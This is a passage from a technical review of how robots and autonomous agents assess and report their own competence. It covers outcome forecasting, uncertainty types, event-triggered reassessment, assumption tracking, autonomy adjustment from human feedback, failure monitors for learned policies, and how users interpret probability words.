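| Task | Recurrent autoencoder | Bell-curve network | Single-future network |
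|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, no noise | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.139 |
| CartPole, random noise in the actions | 0.175 | 0.313 | 0.485 |
| Pusher, no noise | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.139 |
| Pusher, random noise in the actions | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.206 |
| Pusher, strength of the arm hidden | 0.060 | 0.211 | 0.141 |

Some of the alternatives did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which always has a Brier score of 0.25. The autoencoder had the best score in every row, although its advantage was small for CartPole without noise. It was also the best calibrated of the three on Pusher. The Brier scores are harder to judge without the success rates. If the arm succeeded in 90% of its tasks, for example, a constant forecast of 90% would score 0.09.

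The simulated runs can also help answer specific questions. In Pusher, 100 runs from one starting position produced the statement "83% confidence in ball reaching target within 15 seconds". The same runs can show how long the arm is likely to get stuck or how fast the ball may go.

### Separating chance from ignorance

A forecast can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance events, such as a patient stepping into the corridor. More training data can show how often this happens, but not whether it will happen on the next run. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data can reduce. For example, if the robot has rarely driven on wet floors, its world model may not predict its braking distance well.

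This distinction helps a manager decide what to do. When a high risk comes from chance, the manager can accept it or choose another way to do the job. When it comes from ignorance, it may be worth making some test runs first.

The 2022 model covered only uncertainty from chance. *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories* (Acharya, Russell and Ahmed, 2023) added uncertainty from ignorance. Its method trains several neural networks to predict the same runs and measures ignorance by how much they disagree, as the IxDRL toolkit does for its Familiarity dimension. An autoencoder then learns the remaining difference between each network's prediction and the actual run, which the method treats as chance.

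Suppose the hospital robot stops at 10.0 metres, the networks' average prediction is 9.0, and one network predicts 9.4. The average is off by 1.0 metre. The 0.4-metre difference between the one network and the average counts as ignorance, and the remaining 0.6 metres counts as chance. To make a new forecast, the software picks one of the networks and adds a random error from the autoencoder to that network's prediction.

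The researchers compared this method with the earlier autoencoder and a bell-curve network. They used 250 starting situations for a noisy version of Pusher and 250 for a simulated aircraft that had to reach a target in time while carrying a load of unknown weight.

| Task and training data | New method | Earlier autoencoder | Bell-curve network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pusher, full data | 0.072 | 0.391 | 0.416 |
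| Pusher, one tenth of the data | 0.061 | 0.439 | 0.539 |
| Aircraft, more data | 0.190 | 0.272 | 0.712 |
| Aircraft, less data | 0.245 | 0.327 | 0.782 |

The new method had the lowest Brier score in every row, but on the aircraft with less data it was hardly better than a constant forecast of 50%. The earlier autoencoder, which had done well in 2022, was worse than that constant forecast on both tasks. The tests differed in some details, so the scores are not directly comparable, but they show that a world model's good results on one set of tasks may not carry over to another.

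A single probability may not show whether the uncertainty comes mainly from chance or from differences between the networks' predictions. If five networks each predict a 78% chance of success, the main uncertainty is chance. If three predict 96% and two predict 51%, the average is still 78%, but the networks' predictions of the robot's behavior differ. A competency report could show this by giving the range of predicted probabilities alongside the average.

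### When the world model is wrong

The main weakness of outcome assessment is that it cannot account for what the simulator leaves out. Suppose the hospital robot's world model is based only on runs on dry floors, where the robot succeeded in 340 of 350. In 10,000 simulated runs, it might succeed 97% of the time, with a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points. If the next delivery crosses a wet floor, where the robot has succeeded in only 20 of 50 runs, this forecast is badly wrong. Running more simulations would shrink the margin of error but would not correct the forecast.

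The bell-curve network's Brier score of 0.782 on the aircraft shows how large such errors can be. A score that high is possible only if at least 70% of the forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. The network must often have given a high chance of success to flights that failed, or a low chance to flights that succeeded.

Small errors can also accumulate over a long task. If a world model has a 1% chance of going seriously wrong at each step and cannot recover, about 30% of its forecasts will still be on track after 120 steps. The errors may also make the forecasts overestimate the agent's chance of success. If the policy learned from the same world model, training will have encouraged actions that the model overrates, and the model will overrate them again when it forecasts the task.

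Using several networks can expose some of these problems, but, as with Familiarity, the networks may all make the same mistake. Acharya and colleagues also note that the autoencoder adds some epistemic uncertainty of its own, which the method does not measure. They tested the method with less training data, but only in simulation and without changing the conditions after training, so their results do not show whether it would detect a change such as a wet floor.

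Another safeguard is to use one factor to check another. Israelsen and colleagues point out that a low score for model quality should make a user doubt a high outcome score. But model quality has no detailed implementation, and the agent usually supplies the data for all the factors, so a single mistaken assumption can affect several at once. Fixing the competency standard from outside prevents the agent from lowering it, but does not correct the simulated results.

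They also mention conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the errors of past forecasts to attach a calibrated probability to new ones. For an agent like the hospital robot, the method could estimate the chance that the total reward falls within a range chosen by the user. Its usual guarantee assumes that new tasks come from the same mix as the calibration tasks, so a sudden change in conditions can invalidate the guarantee.

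The most direct way to check forecasts is to compare them with real outcomes, using measures such as the Brier score. This requires real runs that include the conditions in which people will use the agent. For the first delivery to a new wing, the developers could make a few supervised trips and compare each one with the simulations. Five successful trips would be consistent with a forecast of 97%, but also with a true success rate of 60%, which would produce five successes in a row about 8% of the time. The agent can also keep checking during the task and repeat the assessment if events differ from the forecast.

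## Detecting during a task that competence has changed

A forecast made before a task can become inaccurate during the task. The hospital robot might set off with a 97% chance of success and then meet a trolley across the corridor or develop a sticking wheel. Repeating the whole forecast every second would catch many such changes, but simulations can be slow. The agent therefore needs a quick way to detect changes and a way to update its estimate when it detects one. One method looks for observations that the agent's world model did not predict. Another checks whether the designers' assumptions still hold, and a third learns from how often people approve the agent's actions or take over.

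### Surprise as a trigger

Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, introduced an algorithm called Event-Triggered Generalized Outcome Assessment, or ET-GOA. It saves the predictions from the first forecast and compares each new observation with them. The comparison uses the surprise index, which is the total probability of all outcomes that the model considered less likely than the observed one:

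SI(e) = sum of p(x) over all outcomes x with p(x) < p(e)

For continuous quantities such as position, the sum becomes an integral. An index near 0 means that the observation is very surprising, and an index near 1 means that it is close to what the model expected. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Before the task, the agent simulates it many times, saves the predicted range of states for every time step and reports its confidence score.
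2. At each step of the real task, it calculates the surprise index for each quantity that the designers chose to monitor, and takes the lowest.
3. If the lowest index is at or below a threshold, the agent simulates the rest of the task from its current state, replaces the saved predictions and reports a new score.
4. Otherwise it carries on with the old predictions and the old score.

Suppose the hospital robot's simulations predict that after 20 seconds its position will be normally distributed around 10 metres along a corridor, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If it is at 9 metres, the index is 0.32, the probability of being at least 1 metre off in either direction. If a trolley has held it up at 7.5 metres, the index is 0.012. With a threshold of 0.05, only the second observation triggers a reassessment. The robot adds the trolley to its map and simulates the rest of the delivery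 from 7.5 metres. If 60 of 100 new runs meet the deadline, compared with 97 of 100 at the start, it reports the drop.

The formula needs a correction for quantities that the agent counts, such as visible obstacles. If the model gives a 97% probability to seeing no obstacles, then seeing none has an index of only 0.03, so the most likely observation would trigger a reassessment. Including outcomes exactly as likely as the observed one raises the index to 1 and solves this.

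Some false triggers are unavoidable. Even if the predicted bell curve is exactly right, the index falls below 0.05 in 5% of checks. With two independent quantities, at least one index falls below 0.05 in almost 10% of checks. An overly wide prediction can instead cause the robot to miss a change. If the standard deviation in the example were 5 metres, the index at 7.5 metres would be 0.62 and the robot would not react.

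### Simulated deliveries in a changing world

Conlon and colleagues tested ET-GOA in a simulated disaster area, a grid of 50 by 50 squares in which a robot had to deliver cargo to one of three goals. Driving over too many craters broke the robot, and dust zones made its movements erratic. It could see craters and dust zones within ten squares. The robot had learned to reach each goal in a world without obstacles, so it had not learned to avoid them and mainly had to choose a good goal.

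One version of the robot chose a goal at random, and another chose the goal that scored highest in a single forecast at the start. The ET-GOA version could change goals after each reassessment. Its trigger compared the visible numbers of craters and dust zones with the predicted numbers, using a threshold of 0.05. Each version attempted 100 deliveries in a static world and 100 in a world where the obstacles moved at step 10 without the robot's knowledge. In the static world, ET-GOA did no better than the single forecast, and both beat random choice. In the changing world, ET-GOA made significantly more deliveries than either alternative.

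A second experiment tested whether the score also rises when a task gets easier. In 100 runs, obstacles appeared at step 10 and vanished at step 30, and in another 100 the order was reversed. The average score differed significantly between the two sequences after each change. This shows that the score responds to both increases and decreases in difficulty, but the experiment did not test whether it matched the robot's actual success rate.

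The experiments favoured the method because the robot's world model had the same rules of movement as the simulated world. The model could be wrong only about where the obstacles were, and the robot's sensor corrected those errors. If the hospital robot's world model covers only dry floors, a wet floor may trigger reassessments, but each could repeat the same optimistic forecast.

### Tests with a detailed simulator and a real robot

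In *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024) moved to a more detailed simulator and a real wheeled robot. They monitored three position coordinates and averaged the lowest index over each run, with 20 runs per condition.

| Condition | Average index in simulation | Average index on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| World model includes the rough ground | 0.88 | 0.91 |
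| World model lacks the rough ground | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Unexpected obstacle blocks the path | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The index clearly separates the conditions, although less sharply on the real robot. The values in the first row are surprisingly high. If the predicted spread matched the robot's real variation, the index for one coordinate would average 0.5, and the lowest index of three coordinates would average no more than that. The world model therefore predicted much more variation than occurred. This overestimate prevents false triggers but can hide small problems.

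The researchers also compared seven thresholds from 0 to 1 in simulation. Higher thresholds triggered more reassessments and kept the score closer to one recalculated at every step. That recalculated score came from the same world model, so the comparison measures how up to date the forecasts were, not how accurate. Calculating the index took 0.003 seconds, while a reassessment with ten simulated runs took about 46 seconds. Conlon and colleagues suggest a high threshold for a Mars rover and a lower one for a food-delivery robot, which constant reassessment would delay needlessly.

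In ten demonstration runs, a box blocked the real robot's path. The robot reported "very bad confidence", the supervisor drove it around the box, and it then reported "very good confidence". The confidence formula printed in the paper, like the one in the same researchers' 2022 study, cannot produce a score that low, so the software must have used a different version. The supervisor was the paper's first author, so the demonstration does not show how other users would respond.

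### Checking the designers' assumptions

A robot's software works reliably only when certain assumptions hold, for example that the camera image is clear and the wheels respond as expected. Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, turned such assumptions into tests that run throughout the task. Designers write an alignment checker for each assumption they can identify and test. Because they will miss some, they also write progress checkers, which measure things like the robot's average speed and how much of the distance it has covered.

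A violated assumption does not necessarily mean that the task will fail, so the robot learns from earlier runs how violations affect the result. For each moment of an earlier run, the software stores the checkers' results and a slowdown factor η. This is the time the robot still needed divided by the time its planner expected it to need. In a new run, the software finds the stored moments with the most similar results and uses their factors:

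predicted total time = time elapsed + planned remaining time × η

Suppose the hospital robot has a deadline of 300 seconds. It has driven for 100 seconds, and its planner estimates another 120. The five most similar moments have factors of 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 2.0 and 2.5. Multiplying the remaining 120 seconds by each factor gives predicted totals of 232, 256, 280, 340 and 400 seconds. More similar moments get more weight. If the three moments with totals under 300 seconds have 75% of the weight, the estimated chance of success is 75%.

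Cao and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot driving to its charger, an agent in a grid maze and a real robot arm arranging nine blocks. In the driving task, they disturbed the camera and wheels by varying amounts. Runs with more violations per second took longer, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89 in the four mazes. They trained the predictor on two mazes and tested it on runs in the other two. In both the driving and block tasks, alignment checkers distinguished successes from failures much earlier than progress checkers did.

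The researchers also changed conditions partway through a few runs. The table compares predictions from each type of checker alone.

| Change during the task | Alignment checkers | Progress checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Camera noise begins while the robot is driving | Predicted chance falls at once | Predicted chance falls slowly |
| Wheel damage is worse than in any training run | Success predicted for a long time | Success predicted for a long time |
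| New walls appear in the grid maze | Predicted chance dips, then recovers until well after collisions begin | Predicted chance falls once collisions accumulate |
| A person moves each block the arm reaches for | Success predicted throughout the interference | Failure predicted after 30 to 40 seconds |

These are single runs, so they illustrate weaknesses but do not show how common those weaknesses are. The wheel damage is the most worrying case because the checkers noticed it, but the predictor had no example of violations this serious, since the stored runs contained only milder damage. In the block task, the checker for movement in the surroundings did not work properly, and no training run had included a person moving the blocks. Using both types of checker helped in the block task and the grid maze, but not with the damaged wheel.

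Conlon and colleagues object that monitoring design assumptions does not show whether a violation will affect the task's outcome. The slowdown factor largely resolves this objection if the record contains similar violations. However, the method requires a lot of engineering. The assessment software for the driving task took more than 2,700 lines of code, compared with about 1,100 for the software that drove the robot. Checking only the sensors required less work and still distinguished successes from failures well, at least with the disturbances used in that task.

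### Estimating whether the first prediction is right

Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, added a model that judges the predictions from assumption tracking. If the estimated chance of success is above 50%, the software treats it as a prediction of success, and otherwise as a prediction of failure. A random forest, a model made of many decision trees, then estimates the probability that this prediction is correct. It uses four inputs:

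- the average distance between the current checker results and the most similar stored ones
- the probability that the first model gave to its predicted outcome
- the time used so far as a share of the predicted total
- the share of the task that the robot has completed

The distance could help with cases like the damaged wheel, where even the closest examples are not very similar. The researchers measured discrimination by AUROC and calibration by expected calibration error. To calculate the calibration error, they sorted the stated probabilities into ten equal ranges and averaged the gap between the stated and observed rates, giving more weight to ranges with more predictions.

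| Model | Driving: AUROC | Driving: calibration error | Robot arm: AUROC | Robot arm: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prediction | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| First prediction with more training data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| Second-level assessment | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

The second-level assessment was far better calibrated, but its AUROC, in the last row, is not directly comparable with the others. It measures how well a model separates correct predictions from incorrect ones, whereas the AUROCs in the first two rows measure how well a model separates successful runs from failed ones. Platt calibration, a standard method, also reduced the calibration error on the driving task to 0.7%, with almost no effect on discrimination.

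A competency report would have to combine the two levels. If the first model predicts failure and the second gives that prediction a 90% chance of being correct, the robot's chance of success is 10%. Cao and colleagues leave to future work the question of how best to combine the levels. The results may be too optimistic for new runs, because the 13,844 samples from the robot arm, like the steps in the StarCraft II analysis, come from far fewer runs.

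### Learning from approvals and overrides

People who supervise a robot give it evidence about its competence whenever they approve an action or take control. *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) uses this evidence to teach an agent how much autonomy to use in each situation. Its main example has four levels of autonomy.

| Level of autonomy | What the human does | What the agent can learn from |
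|---|---|---|
| None | Performs the action | No feedback signal |
| Verified | Decides whether the agent may act | Approval or disapproval |
| Supervised | Watches and can take over | An override, or the lack of one |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | No feedback signal |

The agent combines a model of the task, rules on permitted autonomy and an estimate of how the human will respond. It then plans its actions and levels of autonomy to minimise the expected cost, including the cost of human help. Suppose the hospital robot reaches a door. A porter can open it at a cost of 10, or the robot can try at a cost of 1, plus 2 for supervision. If the porter overrides 20% of attempts and then opens the door, a supervised attempt costs 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 4.8 on average. If the porter overrides 90%, the average rises to 11.1, so the robot should leave the door to the porter from the start.

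Basich and colleagues define competence as the level of autonomy that would have the lowest cost if the agent knew exactly how the human responds. Competence therefore depends on both the human and the agent. A porter who wrongly distrusts a robot will override it more often and so lower its competence, even if the robot can open every door.

The agent has to try new levels to find the best one, but it must ask the human before using a level its rules do not yet allow. The researchers prove that it will eventually use the best level in every situation, whatever it first believes about the human's responses. The proof requires the agent to keep encountering every situation and its estimates of those responses to converge on the truth. The human must also respond consistently and permit every level on some path from the starting level to the best one. The theorem sets no limit on how long this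 takes.

In simulation, a campus delivery robot had to cross roads and open doors without knowing which doors it was allowed to open. When it repeated one task, by episode 150 and after about 275 feedback signals, it used the best level of autonomy in almost all the states it could still reach. It asked for approval for 45.8% of its actions in the first episode. By episode 150 it never asked, leaving 12.5% of actions to the human and doing the rest unsupervised. When tasks were random, it needed 450 episodes and about 375 signals to use the best level in almost all states across the whole campus.

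In the driving simulation, a car had to pass an obstacle by moving into the oncoming lane. The car chose the best level in almost 90% of all states after fewer than 60 signals, and it had rarely or never visited the remaining states. *Competence-Aware Systems for Long-Term Autonomy* (Basich, 2020) mentions an initial test on a working self-driving prototype but gives no results from it.

The driving agent eventually passed the obstacle without supervision, so it stopped receiving feedback. This is efficient if conditions stay the same, but the agent would get no signal from the human if its brakes later wore out. Basich suggests returning the agent to a lower level of autonomy after someone modifies the system, so that it has to qualify for higher levels again. That works for changes the operators know about, and they could schedule occasional supervised runs to catch others.

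### Finding missing features from inconsistent feedback

A supervisor may use information that the agent ignores. For example, the porter may let the robot open light doors but not heavy ones, while the robot records both as closed doors. The porter's consistent decisions then look random to the robot. In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) use this apparent randomness to find features missing from the agent's model.

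The method flags a state if, for some action, no response has a predicted probability above 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ. If δ is 0.2, the robot must predict one response with more than 80% probability. A door with 18 approvals in 20 requests meets this threshold, while one with 10 approvals and 10 disapprovals does not. The software then looks for a feature that the robot's sensors can measure but its model does not use. If all the responses are approvals for light doors and disapprovals for heavy ones, the door's weight explains the inconsistency.

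In a simulated delivery task, the agent correctly identified features that the human supervisor used and operated at a lower cost than an agent with a fixed model. The method cannot find a feature that no sensor measures. It also needs a consistent supervisor, because one who changes their mind could produce the same pattern as a missing feature.

### What each method needs and misses

The methods would respond differently if one of the hospital robot's wheels began to stick. ET-GOA would detect that the robot was behind its predicted position, but a world model that simulated working wheels would underestimate the remaining delay. Assumption tracking could estimate the delay well if earlier runs included a similar fault. A competence-aware system might learn nothing until somebody intervened. If its model did not include the condition of the wheels, it could then attribute the problem to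 the corridor and ask for more help there, even after a mechanic had fixed the wheel.

| Method | What it needs in advance | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| ET-GOA | A world model, quantities to monitor and a trigger threshold | Changes outside the monitored quantities, or ones the world model cannot simulate |
| Assumption tracking | A list of assumptions, working checkers and past runs with violations | Unlisted assumptions, and violations more severe than those in past runs |
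| Competence-aware system | A task model, levels of autonomy and a consistent supervisor | Problems the supervisor overlooks, and changes that occur without supervision |

ET-GOA is the most practical choice when designers have a good simulator but few examples of failure. Assumption tracking suits a robot that designers can test safely under many faults. A competence-aware system is mainly useful for repeated work, because it adjusts over many tasks and may learn too late to help with the current one.

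### Monitoring learned robot policies

These methods are harder to apply to recent robot policies, large neural networks that turn camera images and instructions into movements, because designers often cannot list the assumptions behind a network's actions. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which monitors such policies for two kinds of failure. It detects erratic behaviour from changes in the policy's distribution of actions over time. To detect when a robot moves steadily but makes no progress, it uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text. Sentinel detects failures as they happen rather than predicting them.

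*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to warn before a harmful action. The system first learns from successful and failed runs to estimate risk from the current camera images. A second network predicts how the next group of actions will change the internal representation of those images, and the system estimates the risk of that predicted future. It raises an alarm if either risk crosses a threshold set using successful runs. Training requires only a record of whether each run succeeded, so nobody has to mark when a failure began.

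The table compares ReAP with other monitors on a general-purpose policy called π₀, which succeeded in 80.4% of its simulated tasks. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failed runs with an alarm and the share of successful runs without one. The alarm time is a percentage of the run's length, with missed failures counted as 100%. The combined score also rewards early alarms in failed runs.

| Monitor | Main evidence | Balanced accuracy | Average alarm time | Combined score |
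|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff-DAgger | Uncertainty in generating actions | 0.531 | 16% | 0.454 |
| FIPER | Unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions | 0.866 | 52% | 0.683 |
| RND | Unfamiliar observations | 0.874 | 41% | 0.751 |
| SAFE-MLP | The policy's internal activity | 0.869 | 38% | 0.758 |
| ReAP | Current images and predicted effects of actions | 0.865 | 40% | 0.780 |

A combined score of 0.5 is worthless, because a monitor can get it by never raising an alarm or by raising one at the start of every run. Diff-DAgger's early warnings therefore have little value here. ReAP had the best combined score with all four policies in simulation, although its lead in this table is small. On a different policy, replacing the proposed actions with actions from another run reduced the score of ReAP's prediction network from 0.683 to 0.618, which suggests that the network uses the actions to predict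 risk.

Even an accurate monitor can produce many false alarms when failures are uncommon. If ReAP's 0.865 applied equally to successes and failures, it would catch about 170 of the 196 failures in 1,000 runs but also interrupt about 109 runs that would have succeeded, so almost four in ten alarms would be false. An alarm is also less informative than a competency report because it does not include an estimated chance of success.

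On a real robot, ReAP had the best combined score for stacking plates (0.818) and for picking up cubes (0.718). For folding cloth, it scored 0.603, behind SAFE-MLP's 0.624. The prediction network added about 14 milliseconds to the policy's 67, fast enough to check actions before the robot carried them out. The researchers recorded the alarms without stopping the robot, so the tests do not show how many failures a person could have prevented by stepping in.

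## Turning an assessment into a statement a user can act on

An alarm or an internal score is useful only if it helps somebody decide what to do. Suppose the hospital robot reaches Ward 4 by 10:30 in 60 of 100 simulated runs. If it reports "confidence 0.6", a nurse has to guess what the number refers to. A more useful message would be "60% chance of reaching Ward 4 by 10:30 if the lift is working; a porter would take six minutes". This gives the outcome, the deadline, an assumption behind the forecast and an alternative. To produce it, the software has to store the competency standard and the assumptions along with the score.

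### Six forms of message

| Form | Example | What it conveys | How a user can misread it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | "70% chance of delivery by 10:30" | A likelihood that the user can compare with other options | Overlooking how little evidence is behind it |
| Verbal label | "Delivery is likely" | A rough level of confidence, at a glance | Giving the word a different probability from the designer's |
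| List of conditions | "Reliable on dry floors, often fails on wet ones" | When to expect success or failure | Assuming that conditions not on the list are safe |
| Reason | "The lift door may close too early" | Something that a person might fix | Assuming that the reason is correct, or that fixing it guarantees success |
| Demonstration | The robot reaches for a high shelf and stops short | A physical limit, without words | Taking one attempt as typical, or the movement as a malfunction |
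| Dialogue | "Can you take this to Ward 4?" | An answer to the user's own question | Taking "yes, I know the steps" as a forecast of success |

A user can't always tell from a probability whether the agent has tried every part of a task. If Frasca and colleagues' robot has no success rate for a task, it multiplies the rates for the task's steps, using 0.5 for any basic action it has never tried. With two familiar steps at 90% and one untried step, it would report 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 41%. The user could not distinguish this from a 41% success rate over hundreds of attempts unless the robot added "one step untried".

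Reasons are most helpful when they point to something the user can change. In *A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance* (Frasca and Scheutz, 2022), a robot simulates a task and reports its chance of success, the action most likely to fail and the expected time. For example, the hospital robot might have a 98% chance of getting through the corridor, 75% of using the lift and 95% of passing the ward door. If these chances are independent, it has a 70% chance overall. If the robot reports "70%, and the lift is the main risk" instead of only the number, a porter knows to hold the lift. That step then always succeeds, and the overall chance rises to 93%.

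Movement can also show what a robot is unable to do. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022) describes research on expressive movements in which repeating a movement at a moderate or fast speed helped people understand what the robot was trying to do and why it could not.

### How people read words such as "likely"

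Verbal labels are quick to read, but even experts disagree about what they mean. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, asked 19 professional forecasters in Scotland how many of 100 slopes would avalanche if triggering was "likely". Their answers ranged from 8 to 64, and ten of them said 50 or fewer. In the same study, members of the public gave significantly lower estimates when asked for a number of slopes out of 100 than when asked for a percentage.

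People's interpretation of a word like "possible" also depends on the event it describes. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), they take the same word to mean a higher probability when the event is common and, among equally common events, when it is more severe. A nurse may therefore read "possible collision" and "possible delay" differently even if the robot's software assigns both a 20% chance.

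The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* points out that people also tend to take words for high probabilities to mean lower probabilities than intended, and words for low probabilities to mean higher ones. In health studies, *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* found that people took "very likely" to mean 84% on average and "rare" to mean 10%. If designers describe a 97% chance of success as "very likely", users will probably think the robot is less reliable than it is. If designers write that it "rarely" drops a package when it drops one in 1,000, users may think it drops them a hundred times as often.

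Official definitions of probability words differ. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists "likely" as 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority, 66–100% for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and 60–90% for NATO. Readers also need to see the definition next to the word. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people statements from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. They measured each answer's overlap with the official range, as a percentage of the total range the two covered. The average overlap was 32% when people saw only the words and 66% when the official range followed in brackets. Linking to a table of definitions or showing the range in a pop-up box did not help substantially.

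A label such as "likely (65–75%)" is therefore safer than "likely" alone. A robot that works with one nurse could perhaps learn how that nurse uses such words. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites reviews in which individuals used them fairly consistently, although other studies dispute this. A robot cannot tailor a single message to every reader on a ward.

If a language model writes the report, it may use words like "possible" differently from the reader. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign numbers to 11 probability expressions. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did but generally gave higher numbers. They put "possible" at about 51% on average, compared with 37% for people.

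That test measured what the words mean to a model, not how often the model is right when it uses them. Duan, Liu and colleagues (*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, 2026) had two models answer questions using words of uncertainty, then converted the words to numbers with a table of human judgements. In seven of eight combinations of model and test, the numbers distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than chance. The exception was GPT-4o, an older model, on school mathematics problems, where the numbers did worse than chance.

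Duan and colleagues propose learning the value of each probability word from the model's results. If 90% of the answers whose only such word is "likely" are right, "likely" gets a value of about 0.9. In a competency report, ordinary software could avoid the problem by choosing the word from a tested probability and printing the number beside it.

### Checking that the user has understood

Norton and colleagues describe reporting as a four-stage cycle. Their example is a robot that fetches parts for a person assembling gearboxes.

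1. **Self-assessment:** the robot estimates that it will probably drop a bin of screws.
2. **Communication:** it tells the person that it is unlikely to pick up the bin without dropping it.
3. **Human understanding:** the person hears the message but does not see why, and asks.
4. **Perception of the human:** the robot recognises the question and explains in more detail.

If the person moves the bin to an easier position instead of asking, the robot has to assess itself again, because its chance of success has changed.

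Two measures for the communication stage are comprehensiveness and transmission time. Comprehensiveness is the number of kinds of information in a message divided by the number the robot can express. These kinds include probability, alternatives, objects in the surroundings and how familiar the task is. A message with three of six possible kinds scores 0.5. Transmission time is how long the robot takes to deliver the message. Adding information usually improves comprehensiveness but takes longer, so neither measure is enough by itself.

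Researchers can measure understanding by asking people to repeat the message, as pilots do with instructions from air traffic control, and counting the errors. They can also pause the task and ask what the robot will do next, or record whether people change their instructions. These measures can give different results. For example, 20 nurses might hear that the robot has a 60% chance of delivering a drug on time, when the delivery requires at least a 90% chance. If 19 repeat the figure correctly but only 11 send a porter instead, at least eight heard the message but did not apply it.

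Counting follow-up questions is easier, but users may ask none either because the message was clear or because they weren't listening. Norton and colleagues call their measures a starting point because researchers have not yet thoroughly tested some of them.

### The robot apprentice

Thierauf, Law and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Competent Robot Apprentices*, built a robot that detects its own failures, reports them and works with a person to find another way. It is a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, and its task is to collect parts and a caddy to hold them. It works as follows:

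1. After each action, the robot checks the result. If the caddy is still on the table after an attempt to pick it up, the attempt has failed.
2. It compares its latest results with stored sets of success rates. One set describes normal operation, and others describe faults such as a power failure or a jammed gripper. It selects the set that fits best.
3. It multiplies the success rates of a plan's steps to estimate whether the plan will work.
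4. If failure is very likely, it tells the person and looks for another plan that achieves the same goal.

Suppose closing the gripper fails 1% of the time in normal operation and 98% of the time when something jams it. A single failure is 98 times as likely with a jam, which is strong evidence for switching to the set for a jammed gripper. The robot can then report that it cannot grab other objects either, without trying each one. In one demonstration, it replied that it could not pick up the caddy but could scoop it, then scooped it.

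The robot cannot detect a fault until its commands start to fail. When the researchers cut the power to its motors, it still gave a probability of 1.0 for driving to a screw. It reported 0 for fetching another part only after several commands had failed. Its explanations also varied in quality. In one case it said it could not fetch a screw "because grasping does not grasp", which does not help a user work out what to fix.

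The system plans with action descriptions that engineers wrote, not with a policy learned through reinforcement learning. To use the same method with a learned policy, designers would have to divide its behaviour into named actions and define success for each.

In an online study, 20 people watched videos of five versions of the robot, each responding to an order to pick up the caddy while its gripper was jammed. They rated their trust in each version from 1 to 7.

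| What the robot did | Average trust |
|---|---|
| Failed without acknowledging it | 2.33 |
| Failed, then said it could not pick up the caddy | 2.73 |
| Failed, then said it could not because its gripper was jammed | 3.82 |
| Said in advance that it could not pick up the caddy, then scooped it when told to | 4.01 |
| Said in advance that it could not pick up the caddy, proposed scooping it and did so | 4.53 |

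Each of the last three versions scored significantly higher than both of the first two. Admitting the failure without giving a reason made no significant difference, and the last three versions did not differ significantly from one another. Comparing the second and third versions gives the best evidence about the message itself, because the robot failed in both and only the reason was new. In the last two versions, the robot also moved the caddy successfully, which could explain their higher ratings. Participants had already seen a researcher jam the gripper, so they knew the reason was true. People might also trust a robot more when it gives a plausible but wrong reason, but the study did not test this.

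### A report for the StarCraft II agent

Sequeira and colleagues published results detailed enough to draft a competency report from for their StarCraft II agent. The table's left column is the report, and the right column shows how well the data support each sentence.

| Competency report | Support |
|---|---|
| In 1,000 test games, the agent destroyed the enemy command centre in 36%, lost all its units in 25% and ran out of time in 39%. | **Supported.** The true win rate in such games is plausibly between 33% and 39%. |
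| It does better when it captures a starport and gains aircraft. | **Partly supported.** In the main group of games with aircraft, they destroy the command centre, but the paper gives no win rate. |
| It does worse when it captures a factory and gains tanks, because its units then tend to wander. | **Partly supported.** The pattern appears in three groups of games, again without a win rate. |
| It may do worse when it starts with Marauders than with Marines. | **Needs a count or more runs.** The descriptions of the two Marauder groups mention no wins, but they are only summaries. |
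| The tests did not cover anti-aircraft defences at the command centre, other kinds of task or cooperation with a person. | **Supported** by the design of the study. |
| If the agent has aircraft, keep its ground troops away from enemy units. | **Needs more runs.** The researchers suggest this but did not test it. |
| If it has tanks but no aircraft and its units are wandering, take control. | **Needs more runs.** The games do not show whether a person would do better. |

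The researchers could calculate the missing win rates from the 1,000 recorded games if each condition occurred often enough. Estimating a win rate to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 100 games per condition, and to within 5 points takes almost 400. The rates for Marines and Marauders would be especially useful because a user knows the starting units before deciding whether to delegate.

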